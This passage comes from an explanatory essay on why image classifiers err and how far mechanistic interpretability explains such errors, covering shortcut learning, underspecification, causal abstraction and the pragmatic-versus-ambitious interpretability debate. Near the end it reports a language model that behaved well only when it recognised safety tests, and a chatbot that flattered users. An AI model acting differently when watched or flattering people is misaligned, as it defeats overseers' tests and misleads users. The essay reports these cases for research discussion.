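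The groups can show more than which shortcut a network uses. About 80 per cent of the land birds on water were classified correctly, so the background alone can't explain the errors. One group contained land birds that the network had misclassified as medium-sized. In the data, about 94 per cent of medium-sized birds are water birds, and nearly all of those on lakes are, so the wrong size and the lake together made *water bird* the likely answer.

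In MNIST-Sum, the network adds two handwritten digits. It sometimes misclassified a right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another group of errors, it recognised both 1s but got the sum wrong, because 90 per cent of the pairs of 1s in the data were red and these were not. More examples of unusual 3s would help with the first problem, and more pairs of 1s in other colours would help with the second.

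CB-SLICE can only describe errors using concepts on its list. If the list for a chest X-ray network didn't include the metal token, its descriptions couldn't include it either. Engineers with an ordinary network would also have to build a concept bottleneck model, which might make different errors from the original.

In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that come from an object's surroundings. They trained two kinds of network to label everyday objects in photographs, and compared a good and a poor version of each. For the label *person*, the poor versions made more confusions, and their concepts overlapped more and came from the surroundings more often. In one kind of network, the share of concepts judged wrong rose from 0.20 in the good version to 0.38 in the poor one, and the confusion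 score rose from 0.09 to 0.26.

This comparison doesn't show that the surroundings caused the confusions, since a poorly trained network may be worse in both respects for some other reason. Amjad and colleagues also decided themselves which concepts belonged to a person, and they recommend a proper study with human judges. Their most worrying example is a network trained on images from a railway dataset, which was 95.9 per cent accurate but whose concepts for *person* relied heavily on platforms and staircases. If the network depends on them to recognise a person, it may miss someone standing on the track. One could test this by showing it the same people with the platforms removed.

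### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues found the side markers using heat maps, which suggests that explanation tools can reveal shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on networks with planted shortcuts. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, the researchers altered the training images for one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a striped pattern or blurring the background.

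To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the shortcut's class. For normal networks, the share had to be below 10 per cent.

They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for the importance of named concepts, and rankings of training images by influence. When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, most heat maps highlighted it fairly well. On images without the tag, the heat maps didn't clearly show that anything was wrong, much as the heat map of the misclassified sheep couldn't show that a red square was missing. All three kinds of explanation worked poorly for the unknown shortcuts, and the heat maps and concept scores worked poorly for the blur even when the researchers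 knew about it.

Heat maps also often highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it, so a highlighted marker on an X-ray is only a reason to investigate. DeGrave and colleagues' swaps are much stronger evidence than their heat maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers for networks that relied on a shortcut.

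| What people saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people who hadn't been warned doubt the faulty network more, but not enough to reject it. Seeing influential training images also lowered their rating of a normal network from 4 to 3, so the shortcut didn't cause all of their doubt. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores tended to reject the faulty network.

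*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some kinds of explanation may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all kinds on this task. But a person who has only one network to look at may miss a difference that a measure can detect between two sets of explanations.

A network could tell with 100 per cent accuracy whether a Mount Sinai portable X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. Zech and colleagues found one cue by looking through the X-rays. The emergency department's scanners, from a different manufacturer, stored images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also less common in that department, at 32.8 per cent against 41.1 per cent on the wards, so even a network for use at a single hospital could learn to use the type of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

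### Same training data, different failures

Even knowing the training data perfectly wouldn't explain every pattern of errors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some altered ones.

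| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Unusual settings and angles (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. Networks with similar average accuracy can also make different errors. On ObjectNet, a typical pair of the networks gave different answers for 51 per cent of the photographs, compared with 24.5 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same classes.

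D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally accurate networks the procedure will produce. They also found it among ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in some of their random starting weights. The networks performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The test on the new camera type had only 287 images, but they calculated that chance was unlikely to account for the extra variation.

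They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the most accurate network for the training data has to use the shortcut. In one case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information that wasn't in the picture, so ignoring the ink would have made the network less accurate on the training data. The hospital cue is similar, because as long as pneumonia rates differ so much between hospitals, a network trained on data from both is more accurate at those hospitals if it uses the cue, whatever its random seed.

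An engineer can separate the two by training several copies with different seeds. If they all fail in the same way, the likely cause is the data or another part of the shared procedure. Both can contribute to the same result. All 50 networks show the fall from 75.9 to about 20 per cent on pixelated photographs, and the lack of such photographs in training probably explains much of it. But that lack can't explain why one network gets 17 per cent right and another 22.

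The seed made that difference, but knowing the seed doesn't help predict which photographs a network will get wrong. To predict that, researchers would have to find out what the better networks rely on that the worse ones don't. They could do this by comparing the networks' features, or by altering the photographs and seeing which networks change their answers.

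## Whether the mechanistic level has priority

Many philosophers and researchers think explanations in terms of a network's internal parts are better, or deeper, than explanations that leave them out. The nine cases give this view mixed support.

| Case | Question | Level of the answer | What the answer predicts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee-fly labelled *bee* | Why does *fly* count as an error? | Labels | When many networks fail on the same photograph, its label is often wrong | Correct the label |
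| Microprocessor | Why does disabling one transistor stop a game? | Larger parts, such as adders | Other programs that use the same part will fail too | None tried |
| Largest of four numbers | Which sequences does the network get wrong? | Circuits | Mostly near-ties (not yet counted) | None tried |
| Ten-weight network | Why does it get 1 pair in 13,000 wrong? | Weights | Exactly which pairs it gets wrong | Hand-set weights, which make no errors |
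| Basketball photograph | Why *volleyball* rather than *basketball*? | Features | Deleting certain concepts would correct the answer (untested) | None tried |
| Apple with a note | Why *iPod* rather than *apple*? | All except individual weights | Suppressing a few attention heads prevents many such errors | Suppressing them raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points |
| Panda with invisible changes | Why does such a small change alter the answer? | Features and training data (disputed) | Changes that fool one network often fool others | Adversarial training, at some cost in accuracy |
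| Sheep | Why *dog* rather than *sheep*? | Training data | Retraining without the dalmatian might correct the answer (untested) | None tried |
| Pneumonia detector | Why did it do worse at other hospitals? | Training data | Equal pneumonia rates in training nearly remove the gap | Balanced data, which closed the gap mainly by lowering the score at home |

The level of explanation varies with the question, which favours pluralism, the view that no level is always best. But researchers rarely tried several levels on the same error (the apple case is the main exception), so most of the cases don't show which level would have worked best.

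### The case for looking inside

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers choose a separate tool for each situation. One person gets a heat map and another a list of changes that would have led to a different decision. These tools can help people judge a single output, but they don't show how the network works as a whole, so they give little idea of what it will do in new situations. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing them into working parts, finding out what each part does and intervening to check. The philosopher Marcin Rabiza has defended a similar approach.

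Kästner and Crook give CLIP's mistake about the apple as one example. Ordinary testing had not revealed the weakness, and a heat map that highlighted the note would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Once researchers found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, the mistake was easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook add that nobody can test a network on every input it might receive, so safety requires some knowledge of how it works.

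The apple example supports the priority of the mechanistic level fairly well, since studying the neurons also led to new attacks, such as writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog. The pneumonia detector is a harder case for this view. Even a complete account of its internal organisation would not include how common pneumonia was at each hospital, and without those rates nobody could have predicted how far its score would fall.

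Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic:

- **Model-level:** it is about the neural network itself, not a larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
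- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** a test could show it to be false.

The explanation "the camels in the training data stood on sand" fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it leaves out everything that happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations outside their definition can be useful, so the definition alone doesn't give the mechanistic level priority. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the steps by which it computes its answers, and that researchers should extract this explanation instead of inventing one that merely fits the outputs.

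They therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Suppose one program adds two numbers and doubles the result, while another doubles each number and then adds. Given 3 and 4, both return 14, but the first program computes 7 as an intermediate value, while the second computes 6 and 8. A description of the first program is behaviourally faithful to the second because their outputs always agree, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because their intermediate values differ.

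Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede a good deal to pluralists. They accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, and that every method makes assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that only a few features are active at once. They also treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. Even if true, this may not help explain many errors, because errors often occur where a network has failed to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

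### Explanations that leave out the parts

Pluralists defend the higher levels in several ways. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that several standard accounts of explanation apply to networks, and if they're right, an explanation needn't describe a mechanism. Yao denies that an answer at one level replaces an answer at another. The philosopher Andrés Páez, who puts understanding first, holds that people may understand a network better through a simplified model that isn't strictly true of it, and that the best simplification depends on who needs to understand what.

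Other philosophers defend topological explanations, which cite the pattern of connections in a system without saying what any particular part does. A very small network provides an example that is close to this kind. The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise returns 0. Suppose a network has no hidden layer and returns 1 whenever w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero, where a and b are the inputs. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four requirements:

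| Inputs | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so every network of this shape gets at least one of the four inputs wrong. Adding a hidden layer can fix this. Someone who traced the weights of one such network would learn which inputs it gets wrong, but not that retraining could never remove every error.

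When networks with different weights all make the same error, the error is multiply realised, meaning that many different arrangements of the parts have the same result. Philosophers have long used such cases to argue for higher-level explanations, as Putnam did with his wooden and steel pegs. The weights of any one network can't explain what all the networks have in common.

The argument from multiple realisation works against explanations that cite individual weights, but it is weaker against those that cite circuits. Networks with different weights may contain the same kind of circuit, and researchers found attention heads that carry information about text in all five CLIP networks they searched. If one network makes an error that another avoids, multiple realisation gives no reason to ignore their internal differences.

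### How detailed a cause should be

Pluralists still have to say what makes one level right for a given question. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that causes should be proportional to their effects, including neither too much detail nor too little. His example is Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at red targets and no others. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, the proportional cause is that the target was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because she would have pecked at any other red, and "it was coloured" is too general, because she wouldn't have pecked at a blue target.

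Yablo holds that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck at all. Woodward, in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), thinks this is too strict. Suppose a function returns 6 for both 3 and 22. It seems true that an input of 3 caused the output of 6, even though 22 would have produced it too. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his view, a causal claim can be faulty because it asserts a dependence that doesn't exist, as "it was coloured" does, or because it omits one that does, as "it was scarlet" does.

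In the toy classifier, the explanation "*sand* was 3" leaves out that the network would also have output *camel* at 2.5. "*Sand* was above 1" is too broad, because the network outputs *cow* when *sand* is 1.5 and *shape* is still 2. "*Sand* was above 1.8" has neither problem.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that proportionality fails to pick out a level. An explanation of this kind compares what happened with an alternative, and people are free to choose the alternative. Suppose we compare scarlet with cyan, a greenish blue. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect, just as it does for red and not red. Woodward's 2010 definition therefore gives no reason to prefer red to scarlet. Similarly, "*sand* was 3 rather than 0" satisfies the definition as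 well as "*sand* was above 1.8" does.

One could also require the explanation to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. Franklin-Hall replies that this goes too far in the other direction. If the pigeon also pecks when somebody feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain, the best explanation would be that it saw red or that one of these other things happened. For the cow, the best explanation would be a long list such as "sand, or a tan coat, or a hump-shaped dune".

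A defender of proportionality can answer both points. "Scarlet rather than cyan" leaves out what the pigeon does at every other colour, so by Woodward's standard it omits more than "red rather than not red" does. Colour and tickling can vary independently, so the long list wrongly treats two separate factors as alternative values of one.

But if omitting detail is a fault, it might seem that adding detail always improves an explanation. Franklin-Hall makes this point with the example of a car that speeds up when the driver presses the pedal. We can also use an account of the engine to work out what would happen if one of its parts failed, so on Woodward's approach it should be a better explanation than an account of the pedal alone.

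Franklin-Hall raises a similar objection against mechanists in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016). Mechanists reject explanations that treat a system as a black box, but most of them don't want to describe a nerve cell atom by atom. They prefer the level just below the behaviour in question, such as the channels in the cell's membrane. If describing a system's parts improves the explanation, though, they need a reason not to describe what those parts are made of as well.

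A mechanistic explanation also needs a standard for what counts as a part. Franklin-Hall imagines somebody who explains a nerve cell by cutting it into four equal lengths, each of which affects the next. This seems like a poor explanation, but the quarters pass a well-known test for the components of a mechanism, because changing a quarter can change what the whole cell does, and stimulating the whole cell changes what each quarter does. Ablation has the same problem. If researchers divided an image classifier into four arbitrary blocks of neurons, switching off any block would probably change some answers, but that wouldn't make the blocks useful units of explanation.

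A partial solution is to stop adding detail when more of it would make no difference to the outcome being explained. If *shape* is 2 and *sand* is above 1.8, the toy network answers *camel*, whatever the exact value of *sand* and whichever pixels produced it. The exact value does matter if the question is why the *camel* logit was 4.9. The rule picks a level for each question rather than for the whole network, as pluralists would expect. It doesn't make the choice of parts any less arbitrary, and in a real network one can't assume that the remaining detail is irrelevant, because the pixels that raise *sand* may also affect the answer by another route.

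### Testing a higher-level account by swapping values

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account is true of a more detailed system. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for neural networks that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed from this theory. Researchers write the simple account as a small algorithm and state which activations correspond to each of its variables. They then run the network on one input, but replace some of its activations with those from another input. If the account is true, making the matching swap in the algorithm should always give the same answer as the network.

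Suppose the account of the toy classifier is "if the background is sandy, answer *camel*; otherwise answer *cow*", where "sandy" means a *sand* value above 1.8. The original photograph has *sand* at 3 and *shape* at 2. Two other photographs show cows in meadows, both with *sand* at 0. One has *shape* at 2, and the other, a clear side view, has *shape* at 4.

| Photograph | *Sand* value swapped in | Answer according to the account | Network's logits (*camel*, *cow*) | Agreement |
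|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on the beach | 0, from a meadow | *cow* | 0.4, 4 | Yes |
| Cow in a meadow | 3, from the beach | *camel* | 4.9, 2.5 | Yes |
| Clear side view in a meadow | 3, from the beach | *camel* | 5.3, 6.5 | No |

The account passes two of the three tests. It fails the third because an outline that is cow-like enough outweighs the sand. A better account would be that the network answers *camel* when *sand* is more than 0.9 times *shape*. This passes all three tests, but it is more complicated and would be harder to remember.

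Intervention interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the account agree. A perfect score is 1. Real networks have too many possible swaps to try, so researchers test a random sample. They can also use an optimisation procedure to search for the activations that correspond to a variable, which may be spread over many neurons. But they have no systematic way to decide which accounts to test.

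Causal abstraction narrows the disagreement about priority. A description that mentions no neurons can be true of what a network computes, and researchers can measure how true it is, but they need access to the activations to do so. With this method they can test whether a network relies on the background, but not whether it does so because its training photographs showed camels on sand. To test that, they would have to train another network on different photographs.

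### Many explanations of one network

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) urges the field to examine its assumptions. One is that a network's behaviour has a single correct mechanistic explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. Two of the ways to build XOR from simpler operations are:

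- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

These algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ. If both inputs are 1, the two inner expressions are both true in the first algorithm and both false in the second. One might therefore expect examining the network to show which algorithm it uses.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then found an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations.

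One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. If it adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count every value above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Checking these interpretations against the next layer rules some out, but evidently many remain.

Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit also produced multiple explanations. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and searched for activations that matched each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In all, this one network had more than 45,000 explanations that met the usual standards, most of them incompatible with one another.

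Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer spare parts, but the reduction levelled off after about four functions.

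They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but they couldn't search the rest. Nobody has shown that the problem is as severe in a large image classifier, but the claim that it disappears at that size would need an argument.

This result is awkward for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that a network has a single ideal explanation. They could reply that their standard is stricter, because a faithful explanation has to match the activations at every layer, and a circuit that leaves out half the neurons doesn't. But if every activation had to match exactly, the explanation would be little different from the full trace. If they allow some simplifications, they have to say which ones are acceptable.

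Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to finding more than one explanation. Researchers could choose the simplest, but in their experiments this still left more than one, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron. Researchers could also require a causal reason for everything that an explanation omits, or test each explanation in several different ways. Or they could accept many explanations, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

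Accepting many explanations is reasonable if they have the same implications for everything people want to predict or change. All the XOR circuits produce the same outputs for the four inputs, but their outputs may differ if a neuron fails or an input takes an unusual value. Two explanations of a misclassified photograph could also both reproduce the error but imply different repairs. An engineer would then have to try the repairs to choose between the explanations.

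### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers also disagree about the practical question of how much effort to put into mechanistic explanation. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that more than a decade of mechanistic interpretability research has produced almost nothing useful. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, that would suggest the model had never needed to be so large.

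They also list methods with disappointing results. Some heat maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps can't have shown what the network had learned. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another dataset. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding a circuit in the language model Chinchilla, and the circuit worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

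Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting at the higher level instead. Researchers would look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns, without first working out what each part does. They point out that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than the individual parts.

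The argument from size has the same weakness as Lillicrap and Kording's, since explaining an error doesn't require a summary of the whole network. Hendrycks and Hiscott's better argument is that simplifying a network leaves out unusual cases. Errors are often unusual cases, as they were for the networks that find the largest number. But this is a problem for simple descriptions at any level, including those Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

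Later in 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that progress towards that goal, including its own, had been disappointing. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations, which revealed little about whether they were useful. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for.

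The team now wants researchers to choose a concrete task, try the simplest method first and judge their understanding by the results. Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic that appeared to behave perfectly in safety tests but had learned to recognise when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. They found the direction with only one pair of contrasting prompts and had no detailed account of how the model recognised tests. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, uses the same example to argue for simple methods.

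Suppressing the text heads in CLIP was a similar success, since it prevented many errors before anyone had fully traced how the note led to the answer. The DeepMind team considers the pursuit of full understanding one bet among several and thinks it should also have to show results on real tasks, but doesn't say that others should stop pursuing it. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that this requirement would discourage the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be used.

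*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao, defends the more ambitious goal. Gao compares partial understanding to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The program may fail again because nobody knows why the change helped. He compares mechanistic explanation to using a debugger, which lets programmers see what the program is doing and often shows them that several of their assumptions were wrong.

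Gao also sees progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour in a language model. Gao and colleagues can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they do this by training new models with very few connections, not by explaining existing ones. Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of whether an explanation is complete.

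A commenter on Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible. To be certain of an explanation, a person would have to rule out anything elsewhere in the network that might undermine it, and networks contain too much detail for that. If Gao would accept explanations only more reliable than those from simpler methods, the commenter sees little difference between the two camps. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes their disagreement to the lack of an agreed goal for the field.

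In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the critics but accepts part of their case. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. Studying the insides of networks has also improved them. In 2013, for instance, two researchers developed a way to see what the parts of an image classifier responded to and used it to build one of the best classifiers of the time.

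Potts knows of no clear case in which interpretability has made AI safer. When a version of ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit that caused the flattery. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them.
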